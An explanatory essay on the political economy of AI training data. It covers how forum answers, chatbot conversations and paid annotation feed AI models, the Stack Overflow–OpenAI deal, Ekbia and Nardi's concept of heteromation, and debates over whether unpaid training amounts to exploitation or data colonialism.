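# Power and Wealth Between Technology Companies and the People Whose Data Trains AI

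## How does the public supply the data behind AI, and in what sense is the relationship unequal?

Artificial intelligence depends on data produced by a very large number of people, such as encyclopedia articles, photographs, forum posts, product ratings, computer code, searches and conversations with chatbots. AI developers, the companies that train AI models and sell access to them, collect this data, and a few of them own the most widely used systems. Most of the people who produce the data, called data producers here, receive no payment and had no part in setting the terms. Whether that is unfair and what could change it are questions of political economy, the study of how power, law and ownership shape who produces wealth and who receives it.

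### From activity to training data

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, which a developer adjusts over many rounds until the model predicts its training data well. A chatbot is trained in two stages, both of which use data that comes from human activity. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents. In post-training, the developer turns it into a usable assistant, partly by using people's judgments about which answers are good.

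Much of the text and many of the images used to train AI come from public web pages, which programs called crawlers visit and copy. *The Dimensions of Data Labor* (Li, Vincent and colleagues, 2023) notes that the developers of ChatGPT and the image generator DALL-E drew on billions of pages. Other text comes from licensed archives. The Associated Press gives OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, access to part of its news archive, according to ABC News' *AI is learning from what you said on Reddit*. Platforms also hold posts and ratings, and Meta has sought to train its models on public Facebook and Instagram posts. People also supply some data while doing something else. A person who solves a reCAPTCHA, the picture test that websites use to keep out bots, also labels images for machine learning.

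Conversations with chatbots are a newer source. According to its *Model training notice*, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, trains on conversations that users opt to share, those they submit as feedback, and those flagged for breaking its usage policy. Flagged conversations can therefore be used for training even if the user hasn't opted in. Rating an answer with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down takes a second, but it gives the developer information about people's preferences that crawled web pages don't provide.

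Developers describe their sources in broad terms. Anthropic says it trained Claude Sonnet 5.5, a 2026 model, on a "proprietary mix" of public web text, public and private datasets, synthetic data generated by other models, and possibly user data. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* quotes a description of the earlier Claude 4 models that uses the same phrase and also lists material from data-labelling services and paid contractors. Neither description gives proportions, so an outsider cannot work out from them how much of the training data comes from forum posts and how much from books.

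### The path of one forum answer

A programmer on Stack Overflow, the largest question-and-answer site for programmers, decides whether to answer a question and what to write. Good answers earn the programmer points, which have sometimes helped people find jobs, and the satisfaction of helping a stranger.

People who contribute to Stack Exchange do so under terms that were already set. Every public contribution carries a Creative Commons Attribution-ShareAlike licence, according to Stack Exchange's *What is the license for the content I post?* Anyone may reuse a contribution, even commercially, if they credit the author and share adaptations under the same licence. The site's terms also make contributions "perpetually and irrevocably licensed to Stack Overflow", ABC News reported.

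From then on, the host company controls bulk access. Stack Exchange, which runs the wider network of sites, bars automated collection that breaches its terms or the content licence unless it has given written consent. It used to publish complete copies of its sites every few months for anyone to download. According to Archive Team's *Stack Exchange*, in July 2024 the company moved those copies behind a login and required users to agree not to train large language models on them. The answers kept their open licence, but the most convenient copy now came with a condition set by the company rather than by the people who wrote the answers.

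An AI developer can get the answer by crawling the site or by making a deal. A site owner can ask crawlers to stay away through a file named robots.txt, and Anthropic states that its crawler obeys such requests. Someone who posts on another person's site can't edit that file. In a deal, the developer and the site owner decide. OpenAI's *API Partnership with Stack Overflow* (2024) announced that OpenAI would use the site's content and its community's feedback to improve its models, and would credit the community inside ChatGPT. Stack Overflow would use OpenAI's models in its own products. The announcement promised contributors this credit and further investment in the site, but no share of revenue. Selling access has since become a regular part of Stack Overflow's business. A banner beside *A look back before we look forward* (2026), the company's post about its survey of programmers, advertises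 "Stack Data Licensing" as a way to boost AI performance.

After obtaining the answer, the developer chooses whether to keep it, filter it out or discard it as a duplicate, then trains the model and sets the price of the product. The answer's author may end up paying a subscription for help that draws partly on their own work. Removing the answer from the forum later does not remove the patterns that the finished model has learned. Anthropic's *How do you use personal data in model training* explains that a model identifies general patterns, does not store text like a database and has no access to the original data after training.

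After Stack Overflow's deal with OpenAI, some contributors tried to remove their answers. The site lets users edit answers but not delete them, and one user reported being suspended after replacing highly rated answers with a protest message, according to ITPro's *Stack Overflow hailed its OpenAI partnership as a boon for developers*. The chief executive, Prashanth Chandrasekar, put the number of protesters in the "low hundreds" out of 100 million users. That is weak evidence that the rest approved, because people who don't know about a deal can't protest against it, and people who expect a suspension may not bother.

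### Data labor, unpaid and paid

Li and colleagues define data labor as "activities that produce digital records useful for capital generation". The activity has to create or improve data, and the data has to help someone make money. The work counts whether or not people are paid or know they are doing it, so labelling pictures for a fee and leaving a trail of search clicks both qualify. Taking part in a university's psychology experiment on a crowdwork site may not qualify, because the data may not help anyone make money. The idea overlaps with heteromation, Hamid Ekbia and Bonnie Nardi's term for computing systems that draw economic value from unpaid or poorly paid human work.

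Vincent, Li and colleagues (2021) deliberately use the word "labor" in *Data Leverage*. They draw on earlier work by Imanol Arrieta-Ibarra and others, who argued against treating data as "exhaust", a waste product of using technology that companies may pick up for free. The definition classes an activity as labor based on what its records can be used for. It therefore includes clicking on a link, which a sceptic could say is not work in the ordinary sense because it takes no effort and follows no one's instructions. Whether anyone deserves a wage for these activities is a separate question.

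Most data producers are unpaid, but the industry also employs some. *The Data-Production Dispositif* (Miceli and Posada, 2022) uses the term "data work" for the outsourced collection, labelling and checking of data. Some of this work runs through online platforms, where algorithms manage the workers and a task may pay a few cents, and some through outsourcing firms, which have human managers and pay more per piece. *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (Pidoux, Tighanimine and colleagues, 2025) traced the business across 43 of Africa's 55 countries and 17 firms, mostly serving North American and European clients. The 81 workers surveyed described short contracts, routine overwork and wages below national averages. The researchers designed the survey with a content moderators' union around the union's organising goals, and 81 answers cannot represent the whole industry, but the pattern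 held across companies and countries. These workers can dispute a contract and a wage with an employer, but someone who posts an answer on a forum has no such relationship with the AI developer, so ordinary labour law offers the unpaid public little.

### Six dimensions of data labor

Data labor is so varied that general statements about it often don't hold, so Li and colleagues classify it along six dimensions and ask how each affects two kinds of power. "Power-to" is a person's ability to make decisions about their own data labor, such as stopping it or deleting the data it produced. "Power-over" is the ability to influence what a company does.

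*Legibility* is whether people know that someone is capturing their activity. If they do not know, they cannot choose to withhold their data. But knowledge is not enough, since crowdworkers who need the money sometimes complete tasks they recognise as invasive. *End-use awareness* is whether people understand how the data later makes money. It can fall when new uses emerge for data they have already shared. Someone who published articles in 2012 knew that readers and search engines would find them, but could hardly have known that they might be used to train language models.

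The *collaboration requirement* can both help and hinder people who want to stop producing data. Those who produce it together, such as the members of a forum, can organise, but anyone who leaves alone loses the company of the others. People who produce data in isolation don't face that loss, but they have no one to stop with. *Openness* is whether the resulting data is available to all. If only one company holds the data, it may honour a request to delete it. When data is open, anyone can download it, including AI developers, and deleting the original does not remove their copies.

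*Replaceability* is how easily someone else could supply the same thing. Almost anyone can correct a typo, but few people can write in a language that existing datasets barely cover. Li and colleagues compare those few to translators of rare languages, who can ask for more. The last dimension, *livelihood overlap*, is whether the person also earns a living from the activity. If so, an AI system may compete with the people whose work trained it.

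The table applies all six to three people. Li and colleagues did not classify chatbot conversations, so the last column extends their treatment of search queries to them.

| | Wikipedia editor | Illustrator who posts work online | Chatbot user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legibility | High: each edit enters a public history | Mixed: posting is deliberate, but crawling is invisible | Mixed: depends on knowing the training settings |
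| End-use awareness | Partial | Low for work posted before image generators, higher now | Partial |
| Collaboration | High | Low | Almost none |
| Openness | Open by design | Open in practice, with or without consent | Closed: the company holds the record |
| Replaceability | High for typos, low for rare languages and regions | High for one picture, lower for a distinctive style | High for everyday questions, lower for expert work |
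| Livelihood overlap | Rare | Very high | Varies: high for a programmer's coding sessions |

The illustrator is in the worst position of the three, with an income at stake, no colleagues to act with and little control over copying. The Wikipedia editor belongs to a community that could act together, but has deliberately given up the right to exclude anyone from using the work. The chatbot user has the most direct control, since a setting can keep most conversations out of training, but one person's refusal makes no visible difference to a company with millions of other users.

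Li and colleagues also mention how long data stays useful, which matters mainly to companies. A traffic model constantly needs new data, while an image dataset can stay useful for years. The longer old data stays useful, the less a company loses when people stop supplying more.

### Four kinds of inequality

The relationship is unequal in money, information, control over terms and the ability to leave. One of these inequalities can exist without the others. A paid annotator receives money but has almost no say over the terms, while a Wikipedia editor may not want money but still object to a commercial use of their work.

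The most familiar inequality is in *money*. Vincent and colleagues wrote that the economic winnings from data-dependent technologies go entirely to technology companies. This is close to true of income and ownership. ABC News reported that selling AI developers access to posts that users wrote and volunteers moderated helped Reddit go public in March 2024, and that investors pushed the company's value close to $9 billion seconds after trading began. But the claim goes too far if it covers all benefits, because people also get search engines, forums and chatbots, often for free. Nor can we work out from the gap in money what any one person is owed. Li and colleagues call the monetary value of a single data point "largely nebulous and speculative".

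Inequality in *information* means that the developer knows which data it collected and what it did with them, while the people concerned mostly do not. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. In August 2026, the AI Accountability Lab, an Irish research group, assessed 39 summaries and found 20 still missing (*Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*). The group found some of the published summaries only by accident, so people without its expertise, such as illustrators, are unlikely to find them.

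*Control over terms* is the power to write the rules and change them. *Secondary Stakeholders in AI* (Ajmani, Abdelkadir and Chancellor, 2025) proposes that meaningful participation should have three levels, each depending on the one before: being informed, consenting, and having agency, which is the capacity to shape what comes of one's participation. The paper uses these levels to interpret interviews with 12 people. By this standard, terms of service are weak. A person who clicked "I agree" years before chatbots existed was not informed about them, so the click was not consent to training. Even a clear notice with a real choice would provide consent but not agency, because people could accept or refuse the terms but not help write them.

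The *ability to leave* means being able to stop supplying new data and to take back the old, and both are hard. Vincent and colleagues cite research showing that people struggle to give up products that benefit them. They also cite a study of former users of the dating app Grindr, in which only a minority of those who deleted the app tried to close their accounts or remove their data. Sarah Gilbert, a volunteer Reddit moderator who studies online communities at Cornell University, told reporters, "There's nowhere to go except just completely going offline".

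People who leave a platform can still supply AI developers with data. Programmers asked 207,000 questions on Stack Overflow in March 2014 and 1,304 in July 2026, a fall that Huxiu's *Stack Overflow快死了，新提问竟比内测时还少* (2026) attributes to strict moderation and the arrival of AI tools. Many of the missing questions now go to chatbots, in private conversations whose records AI developers hold. The old answers remain on the site, and in October 2026 a Stack Overflow vice-president, in a post that Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026) quotes, still counted AI training among the uses of the site's content.

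## What did Ekbia and Nardi ask computing researchers to do?

In two short papers, from 2015 and 2016, Hamid Ekbia and Bonnie Nardi asked researchers in human-computer interaction (HCI) to make political economy part of their work. HCI is the field that studies how people use computers and how to design systems for them. Making political economy part of it meant asking of any design how much wealth it creates, who receives that wealth and who does the work. Ekbia and Nardi both published in HCI themselves. Ekbia, then at Indiana University, studied how computing and capitalism shape each other. Nardi, at the University of California, Irvine, had written an anthropological account of the online game World of Warcraft.

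The papers came out before generative AI reached the public. Their examples are social media, video games, smartphone apps and Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do very small tasks for very small payments. Neither paper discusses training a model on public writing, so applying their arguments to that kind of training extends them.

### Heteromation

The papers build on an idea from Ekbia and Nardi's *Heteromation and its (dis)contents* (2014). They describe automation as an attempt to keep people out of a system at nearly every point, and heteromation as giving users tasks that are essential to the system. Heteromation therefore brings back people whom automation pushed out, but on different terms and often without pay.

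A self-service checkout shows the difference between automation and heteromation. If a shop fully automated its tills, nobody would need to scan the groceries. At a self-service checkout, the customer scans them without being paid. In a conference talk, *Why I Haven’t Learned to Stop Worrying and Love the Bomb*, Nardi (2017) said that in automation the machine "gives labor", and in heteromation it "takes labor".

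*On the Margins of the Machine* (Ekbia, Nardi and Šabanović, 2015) applied the idea to PARO, a furry robot seal for people with dementia. Its inventor described it as acting autonomously. But when researchers observed PARO in a US nursing home, residents often ignored it until staff or relatives encouraged them to interact with it. Staff also had to place it away from distractions. Staff and relatives therefore did some of the work credited to the robot. Nursing homes pay their staff, so the case is better evidence of hidden work than of unpaid work.

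Ekbia and Nardi later broadened the idea of heteromation. In 2014 the term described how a system divides tasks between people and machines. By 2018, in *From Form to Content*, they were calling it "a new method of capital accumulation". Both versions cover someone who corrects a chatbot's mistake, because the system has passed a task to its user. Only the broader version covers someone who wrote an article in 2012 that a crawler copied ten years later, since nobody gave that person a task.

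In their book *Heteromation, and other stories of computing and capitalism*, Ekbia and Nardi (2017) sort this work into five kinds. The table gives examples, mostly from the book. The picture-labelling game comes from Nardi's essay *Inequality and Limits*, which is about sharing wealth in an economy that consumes less.

| Kind of labor | Example | What the organisation gains |
|---|---|---|
| Communicative | Posting on social media | Personal data that helps it sell advertising |
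| Cognitive | Labelling pictures in a Google game | A labelled image collection |
| Creative | Writing add-ons for a video game | New features that its own staff did not have to write |
| Emotional | Helping a neighbour use a banking kiosk | Customers served without bank staff |
| Organizing | Reviewing products | Quality control at little cost |

The banking kiosks in shops and offices far from Brazil's cities are supposedly self-service, but shop owners and internet café workers explain the screens, make repairs and give advice. In *What is digital labor and how does it change us?* (2021), a review of the book, Lilly Irani, who studies online piecework, writes that these helpers receive no share of what the bank earns from their help. The helpers said they did it out of civic feeling and because they valued their relationships with the people they helped.

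*Automation and Heteromation* (Nardi and Ekbia, 2017) roughly divides the people who take part in heteromated systems into the "seduced" and the "forced". Games attract the first group with mental stimulation, and social media does so with small signs of approval such as likes. The second group has little choice, because the staffed till has gone or because a site controls access to something they need. Mechanical Turk workers earned about $2 an hour, according to Nardi and Ekbia, and many needed the money for basic living expenses. How a company or project presents a task also matters. Irani quotes the book's remark that designers of citizen science projects, in which the public helps to collect or classify data, "give the impression that participants volunteer and are not working for free".

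Berg's (2017) review of *Heteromation, and other stories of computing and capitalism* for a labour journal describes two US lawsuits over such work, both of which judges dismissed. In one, a user accused Google of using the second image in its reCAPTCHA tests to get free transcription. In the other, people who wrote reviews for Yelp, a site that rates local businesses, claimed the minimum wage.

The idea that audiences and users work for media companies is much older. Dallas Smythe, a Canadian communication scholar, argued in 1977 that commercial broadcasters' real product is the audience, whose attention they sell to advertisers, and that watching is therefore a kind of work. In 2000 the Italian theorist Tiziana Terranova described the volunteers who ran chat rooms and built websites as "free labor", meaning both unpaid and willingly given. Ekbia and Nardi added an account of the machine's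 role, in which companies rely on people for the steps that software can't do or can't do cheaply.

One difficulty is that the term covers very different kinds of work. A person who reviews a restaurant for fun and a person who labels images for $2 an hour to pay the rent are both heteromated workers, but a wage would matter far more to the second. The next section is about whether unpaid work that people enjoy can still be exploitation.

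### Four concepts for designers

*The Political Economy of Computing* (Ekbia and Nardi, 2015) is a four-page article in *Interactions*, a magazine for HCI researchers and designers. Ekbia and Nardi accept that their colleagues know the economy and technology affect each other, but complain that this knowledge rarely reaches the field's theories or designs. Researchers tend to prefer cultural subjects, and designers who work for corporations may feel unable to raise economic ones. The article offers four concepts as a starting point.

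*Value* is about how wealth is created. Ekbia and Nardi follow the geographer David Harvey in describing capital as money continually used to make more money, and say that capitalism must grow by an average of 3 percent a year to persist. Computing has supplied much of the recent growth. They cite Mark Zuckerberg's 2013 plan to connect five billion people to the internet, which they interpret as an attempt to turn nearly everyone old enough to use a device into a customer. The 3 percent figure is doubtful, since Japan has grown far more slowly for decades and is still capitalist. But the main point, that companies build systems to make money and design them accordingly, doesn't depend on that figure.

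Ekbia and Nardi say that *class* comes from owning and controlling the means of production, which lets some people hire others. They argue that salaried executives and knowledge workers have changed the class structure without removing this division. HCI researchers record the age, gender and ethnicity of the people they study, but not their class. As a result, they cannot find out whether a design favours one class over another. Ekbia and Nardi see the effect in smartphone apps, most of which, they say, help people find good restaurants rather than good jobs, or organise flash mobs rather than unions. This is an impression, since they did not count apps.

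*Labor* includes poorly paid tasks on Mechanical Turk as well as the unpaid writing, rating and searching of ordinary users. Ekbia and Nardi disagree here with admirers of peer production, in which volunteers make something together, as on Wikipedia. The volunteers may enjoy it, but free content can reduce the income of people who used to sell similar work. Illustrators now make much the same complaint about image generators, which are trained partly on the illustrators' own pictures.

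*Social control* is about how a society gets people to behave as it expects. Large bureaucracies once controlled their employees closely for eight hours a day and left them alone in the evening. With digital devices, an employer can reach and monitor them at any time. But coercion doesn't fully explain this control, because people are also committed to these technologies. Ekbia and Nardi grant that people have good reason to be, given how much information and communication they get in return. They say researchers do not yet understand how such commitments form.

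Ekbia and Nardi then turn the concepts into questions for designers, though none is specifically about social control. *Economically informed design* means asking what economic value a system generates. It adds to value-sensitive design, an existing approach that considers values such as privacy, trust and informed consent. *Class-conscious design* means asking who benefits most and who is economically left behind. *Labor-friendly design* means asking what division of labor a system creates, and whether this improves people's lives, including their health, education and family life.

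### Asking the questions of a chatbot

Suppose a developer trains its chatbot on conversations that users agree to share. A self-employed bookkeeper asks how to record a partial refund and gets a wrong answer. The bookkeeper explains the mistake, receives a correct answer and gives it a thumbs-up.

The bookkeeper saves some time. The developer may receive a subscription fee, and it also gets a record of an error, an expert's correction and a rating, material it might otherwise pay a contractor to produce. The contractor's fee puts a rough upper limit on what the record is worth to the developer, because it could buy a substitute at that price. The actual value is probably much lower, since other users will have made the same correction. Over millions of conversations, though, the total could be large. Nardi concedes that "we do not have ways to calculate the value of the uncompensated labor".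 It is hard to calculate here because the answer depends on whether one prices a single conversation or the whole collection.

As for who benefits most, the developer's owners gain if better answers bring in more customers. The bookkeeper gains too, perhaps by taking on more clients. A junior bookkeeper whose employer decides to use the chatbot instead may end up worse off, and may never have used it. To find out how common each outcome is, the developer would need to know the occupations and incomes of its users and of people who compete with its product. HCI researchers have not usually collected this information, which was Ekbia and Nardi's point about class.

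Automation and heteromation overlap here. The chatbot does some of the work by drafting the explanation, but it also relies on the bookkeeper's labor to check and correct the draft. The bookkeeper may be happy with this exchange today, but a model trained on enough corrections may need fewer bookkeepers to check it. A designer who judges the system only by user satisfaction will miss that possibility.

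A question about social control would have been useful here. In their 2017 essay, Nardi and Ekbia complained that Yelp showed its own preferred reviews first unless users changed a setting on every visit. They also asked whether people whose work supports a company should share in governing it. A sharing setting lets the bookkeeper refuse to supply data but gives no say over how the developer uses the data it does get, or what it charges for the result.

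The questions work less well for people who are not users, because HCI starts with a person using a system, and most of the people who supplied a language model's pretraining data never used the model. The chatbot could answer some questions about refunds before the bookkeeper arrived, because other people had written textbooks and forum answers about them. The questions cover those writers only as people the design may have left behind.

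### Marx, Stiglitz and user needs

Ekbia and Nardi presented the argument in *Social Inequality and HCI* (2016) at CHI, a leading conference in human-computer interaction. A chart in the paper shows wages staying flat after 2008 while profits and share prices rise. The paper then gives a short history of political economy to show that people once studied the economy together with politics and morals.

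In this history, Adam Smith, David Ricardo and John Stuart Mill were moral philosophers as well as economists. They wrote about the division of labor and the distribution of resources during the Industrial Revolution, when both were changing fast. Karl Marx treated economic arrangements as products of history rather than nature. Neoclassical economists later tried to build a science modeled on mathematics and indifferent to moral values. Ekbia and Nardi argue that their approach was less neutral than it seemed, because the discipline helped create the markets it presented as natural. Politics then returned to economics. Neoliberals proposed markets as the best way to organise human affairs in general, neo-Marxists studied finance and globalisation, and other schools looked at institutions, domestic work and the environment.

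Ekbia and Nardi take from Marx the claim that production "creates the consumer", meaning that companies make both products and the desire for them. They apply this to "user needs", a phrase designers use for whatever a product might help people do. They suspect that many of these needs are wants or distractions that companies have encouraged. If so, heavy use of a product doesn't show that people needed it, and is a weak defence of the terms on which they use it. But a want that began with a company can still be worth satisfying. For example, few people felt a need for web search before it existed, but most would not give it up now.

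Ekbia and Nardi draw on Joseph Stiglitz, who won a Nobel Prize for work on markets with imperfect information, to argue against trusting markets to regulate themselves. Stiglitz disputed Adam Smith's "invisible hand", the idea that people who trade in their own interest also serve everyone else's. He found that when some people know things that others don't, markets are not efficient unless governments regulate them. His finding fits the gap in information between AI developers and data producers.

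The paper then cites the 40 million Americans below the poverty line and more than two million in prison, and concludes that "a working market should not produce these outcomes". That does not follow from Stiglitz's work. Economists call an outcome efficient if nobody could be made better off without making someone else worse off, so an efficient market can leave many people poor. If everyone knew exactly what their data was worth, prices might be more accurate but wealth just as unequal. The case for distributing wealth differently needs a reason other than market failure.

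Ekbia and Nardi propose three steps for HCI. One, *historicizing*, means studying how computing and capitalism have changed together. Early HCI theorists looked for fixed features of how people interact with computers. Later researchers took more interest in history, but mostly in the history of their own field.

*Contextualizing* means looking beyond the immediate setting. HCI researchers had already left the laboratory to watch people in their ordinary surroundings, but a study of one place can miss outside influences on it. For instance, watching programmers answer questions on Stack Overflow would teach a researcher a lot about why they do it, but nothing about the company's licensing deals.

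*Politicizing* means accepting that design choices are political. Ekbia and Nardi see pressure to be "apolitical" as a way to silence dissent. They don't explain how researchers who follow this advice should avoid finding only what their politics led them to expect.

### Sharing the wealth

Ekbia and Nardi say little in their 2016 paper about how to distribute wealth. They ask why HCI has so few studies of labor and trade unions, and whether researchers could investigate ways to spread wealth more evenly, "such as public benefit corporations and employee owned companies". A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose legal charter also commits it to a public purpose. In an employee-owned company, the workers hold all or much of the stock.

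Neither employee ownership nor public benefit corporations do much for data producers. Employee ownership would share an AI developer's profits with its engineers, who are already well paid, and not with the people who wrote its training data. A public benefit corporation must consider the public's interests, but it doesn't have to pay the public. Anthropic is one, and OpenAI has run its business through one since 2025, yet neither company pays people who write on the open web by default.

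Nardi goes further in the essay on limits. Taxes could redistribute profits alongside these company forms, and a guaranteed basic income could support people who do digital work from home and consume less. Nardi sees nothing inherently wrong with the work, which many people do with enthusiasm, but thinks the political arrangement around it has to change. These proposals are hard to reconcile with an appeal to designers, because legislatures set taxes and shareholders decide who owns a company. Designers can change a default setting or make unpaid work more visible, but the 2015 article admits that they may have little room to reshape the wider economy.

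### Universities and the industry they study

Another reason researchers might be slow to respond is the way big data is usually defined. *Big data, bigger dilemmas* (Ekbia, Mattioli and colleagues, 2015), a literature review from Indiana University, observes that most definitions concern its size, the methods needed to process it or the limits of the human mind. Few cover the economic and political changes behind it. The review therefore also treats big data as a "computerization movement", in which a loose coalition promotes a technology by promising a better society, and the gap between that promise and economic reality tends to be overlooked.

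Universities belong to that coalition. In 2007 Google and IBM, working with the US National Science Foundation, began offering universities hardware, software and start-up grants to teach computing on large computer clusters. By 2013 nearly 26 American universities taught courses on big data with support from technology companies. According to the 2015 article, designers employed by companies may feel constrained. The review shows that academics also have ties to the industry. These ties give researchers a reason to avoid awkward questions about profit, but don't prove that anyone did.

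### Criticism of the call

Ekbia and Nardi acknowledged that their design questions require "metrics and analyses not yet part of current HCI research and practice". Without them, two designers could reach opposite answers about who benefits most from the same app and have no way to settle the disagreement.

Raghavan and Pargman, in *Means and Ends in Human-Computer Interaction* (2017), tried to make the call more practical. They combined it with two arguments about ecological limits, and acknowledged that the combined demands might seem "too broad to be useful in guiding system design". They proposed "disintermediation", in which a designer looks for layers that stand between people in a system and removes those the system doesn't need. A company no longer in the middle can't take a cut, collect the data or control who says what, so the method responds to all four of the 2015 concepts. One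 of their examples is Hoffice, a network that began in Stockholm in 2013, whose members work in one another's homes for a day instead of renting an office. It had thousands of members, but Raghavan and Pargman knew of no scientific research on it.

Disintermediation gives designers an approach to try, but still no way to measure who gains. It would also solve only part of the problem with AI. If the bookkeeper's chatbot ran entirely on the bookkeeper's own computer, no conversation would have to reach the developer, but the people whose writing trained the model would be no better off.

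Irani raises different objections. While praising the book for connecting activities that scholars usually study separately, such as gaming, elder care and banking, Irani faults it for not engaging with recent feminist and race scholarship on digital work, which complicates its explanation of why people take part. Lisa Nakamura, for example, describes how Black women on Twitter did unpaid moderation for the platform when they reported the harassment they received. They did this to protect themselves, so they were not seduced into the work, nor were they forced into it in quite the same way as customers who have to use a self-service till. Irani also argues that Mechanical Turk revives an old hierarchy in computing, which placed celebrated scientists above the human "computers" who did calculations for them. If that is right, class alone would not fully explain who ends up with the worst-paid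 work.

Irani also criticises the book's chapter on utopias, which discusses reforms such as a universal basic income. Irani notes that the chapter mostly responds to economists and business writers and neglects social movements that already fight for democratic control of technology. It describes indigenous movements as "disconnected" and "doomed". Irani cites as counterexamples Standing Rock, where Native Americans and their allies organised against an oil pipeline, and the Tribal Digital Village, a project in which indigenous communities built their own technical infrastructure. The objection also applies to the two papers, which address researchers and designers and give less space to what data producers could do for themselves.

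### How far the field took it up

Some HCI researchers were working on labor before Ekbia and Nardi's call. Irani and Silberman's *Turkopticon* (2013) presented a system that lets Mechanical Turk workers rate and publicise how employers treat them. It gave workers information that employers had and they lacked, an imbalance of the kind Stiglitz wrote about. Irani's later history, also called *Turkopticon*, follows the project from 2009 to 2024, as it grew from software into an effort to organise workers. The history opens with Sherry Stanley, a Mechanical Turk worker in West Virginia, who says that workers know what they need from Amazon and are "organizing to get it".

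In *The 2016 U.S. Election and HCI* (CHI 2017), Brent Hecht called income inequality caused by computing "a critical HCI problem" and warned that researchers would have to define new problems that they could solve. He suggested first making people aware of the value they bring to intelligent technologies, then building tools that let them act together. Four years later, he co-wrote the data leverage paper with Vincent and colleagues, bringing together research on what happens to a system when people withhold, alter or redirect their data. This work provides some of the measurements that Ekbia and Nardi's 2015 article lacked. For example, it can draw on studies of how much a model's performance improves as its training data grows.

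However, the later research has other intellectual roots. Vincent and colleagues trace the idea of data as labor to Eric Posner and Glen Weyl, who want people to bargain over data through unions, and to Imanol Arrieta-Ibarra and others, who argue for some form of payment. These are proposals for a fairer market in data, whereas Ekbia and Nardi question how far to rely on markets. Class has also received less attention than labor. In 2023, Li and colleagues classified data labor along six dimensions, none of which covers who owns what. The closest, livelihood overlap, concerns income.

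Outside HCI, economic criticism of technology had become familiar by 2026. In *The Mechanic and the Luddite*, a review of Jathan Sadowski's book on technology and capitalism, Forelle (2026) recalls a time when many scholars hoped computers would democratise access and distribute wealth, a time that "now feels far behind us".

Nardi took the argument in an ecological direction and, with Vishal Sharma and Neha Kumar, proposed a "post-growth" HCI in 2023, which would stop treating economic growth as the purpose of new technology. Supporters held a workshop on it at CHI in 2024. In 2025 some of them were still urging colleagues to take up political economy and complaining that many avoided it.

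## Is it unfair to train AI on people's data without paying them?

Ekbia and Nardi wanted computing to spread wealth more evenly, but a general concern about inequality doesn't explain why data producers have a special claim on AI developers. A developer could be too rich for reasons that have nothing to do with its training data. Critics have offered at least five explanations of what is wrong with unpaid training, and someone can accept one and reject the rest.

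### Exploitation

The simplest complaint is that a company exploits people if it profits from their work without paying for it. Tiziana Terranova meant something like this when she described free labor online as both "enjoyed and exploited". *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work* (2025) applies the charge of exploitation to generative AI, and argues that training on copyrighted work without licences or fair payment devalues the labor of musicians, writers and artists.

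*User-generated content, free labour and the cultural industries* (Hesmondhalgh, 2010) examines what "exploitation" means in such claims. The word can simply express disgust at one person using another. Its more precise meaning comes from Marx, and the sociologist Erik Olin Wright breaks it into three conditions. One class's welfare must depend on another's deprivation, the poorer class must lack access to important productive resources such as property, and the richer class must appropriate the poorer class's labor.

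A programmer whose forum answer helps train a chatbot arguably meets two of these conditions. The developer benefits from the programmer's work, and few programmers could afford a data center. But the developer does not need the programmer to be poor, since a rich programmer's answer would train the model just as well. In Marx's account of wage labor, by contrast, workers accept bad terms because they own nothing they could live on. Paid annotators who take very low wages because they need the money fit that account much better than forum users do.

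The media scholar Mark Andrejevic looked for a less direct kind of force behind the exploitation. In Hesmondhalgh's account of the argument, unsatisfying jobs drive people online to seek company and some control over what they make, and the companies that own the sites profit from monitoring them. Andrejevic argued that users are exploited through the data sites collect about them, not through what they deliberately create. Hesmondhalgh thought the link to force was too vague and that the argument reduced the wish to communicate to a reaction against bad jobs. Generative AI has also blurred Andrejevic's distinction, because developers now train models on what people deliberately create.

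Hesmondhalgh also argues that wages are not the only meaningful reward. People who built the early internet without pay gained skills, solved their own problems and contributed to something they believed in. Amateur football coaches help develop players who make money for professional clubs, yet few people think the clubs owe every coach a wage. Paying for all such activity could turn things people do for their own sake into market transactions.

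This is a good objection to a wage for every click, but it doesn't apply to everyone. Hesmondhalgh does condemn one kind of unpaid work, internships in the media industries, partly because they depress other workers' wages and favour young people whose families can support them. If clients use an image generator instead of hiring illustrators, the concern about wages applies to the illustrators too, even if they enjoyed drawing the pictures. *The Ethics of Generative AI* (2025) observes that outputs that mimic human work make the connection to the original workers easier to see.

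### Dispossession

The media and data scholars Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias argue that the problem is broader than unpaid work because companies are appropriating human life itself as a raw material. *The decolonial turn in data and technology research* (Couldry and Mejias, 2022) compares this with the seizure of land, resources and labor that began historical colonialism. Couldry and Mejias use "data colonialism" literally, where others had used it as a metaphor. They mean a new stage of colonialism that may support a new stage of capitalism, much as plantations and seized land supported industrial capitalism.

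Couldry and Mejias's argument depends on their view that colonialism was at its core a claim by a few people to the whole world's resources, and that violence was one of several ways to enforce it. They argue that technology companies make a similar claim when they treat data about people's lives as theirs to collect. Couldry and Mejias cite the legal scholar Julie Cohen, who compares this attitude to *terra nullius*, the colonial doctrine that land belonged to nobody and was therefore free to take.

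María Soledad Segura and Silvio Waisbord, who study Latin American media, reply that platforms do not expand through brutal physical violence, and that "data extractivism" would be a more accurate name than "data colonialism". Couldry and Mejias answer that colonial rulers also relied on law and on supposedly scientific data collection, so dispossession can happen without physical force. They accept that violence plays a smaller part today and that data colonialism has two centres, China and the West.

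Much of the horror of colonialism lies in killing, enslavement and the loss of land people needed to survive. A definition that leaves these out can still cover the use of people's data, but calling something colonial then no longer tells us how bad it is. Antonio Casilli, who supports a decolonial approach to digital labor, warned against treating every unequal relationship between countries as neocolonial.

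A second difficulty is that data is a nonrival good, which one party can use without leaving less for others. A farmer can't plant a field that a settler has seized, but an illustrator still has a picture after a crawler copies it. The illustrator can still lose paid work, though. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (Chan, Bradley and Rajkumar, 2023) points out that someone who would have hired an artist may pay OpenAI to use DALL-E 2 instead. Likewise, people who get answers from a chatbot don't visit the websites those answers came from, so the sites lose advertising revenue and perhaps future contributors.

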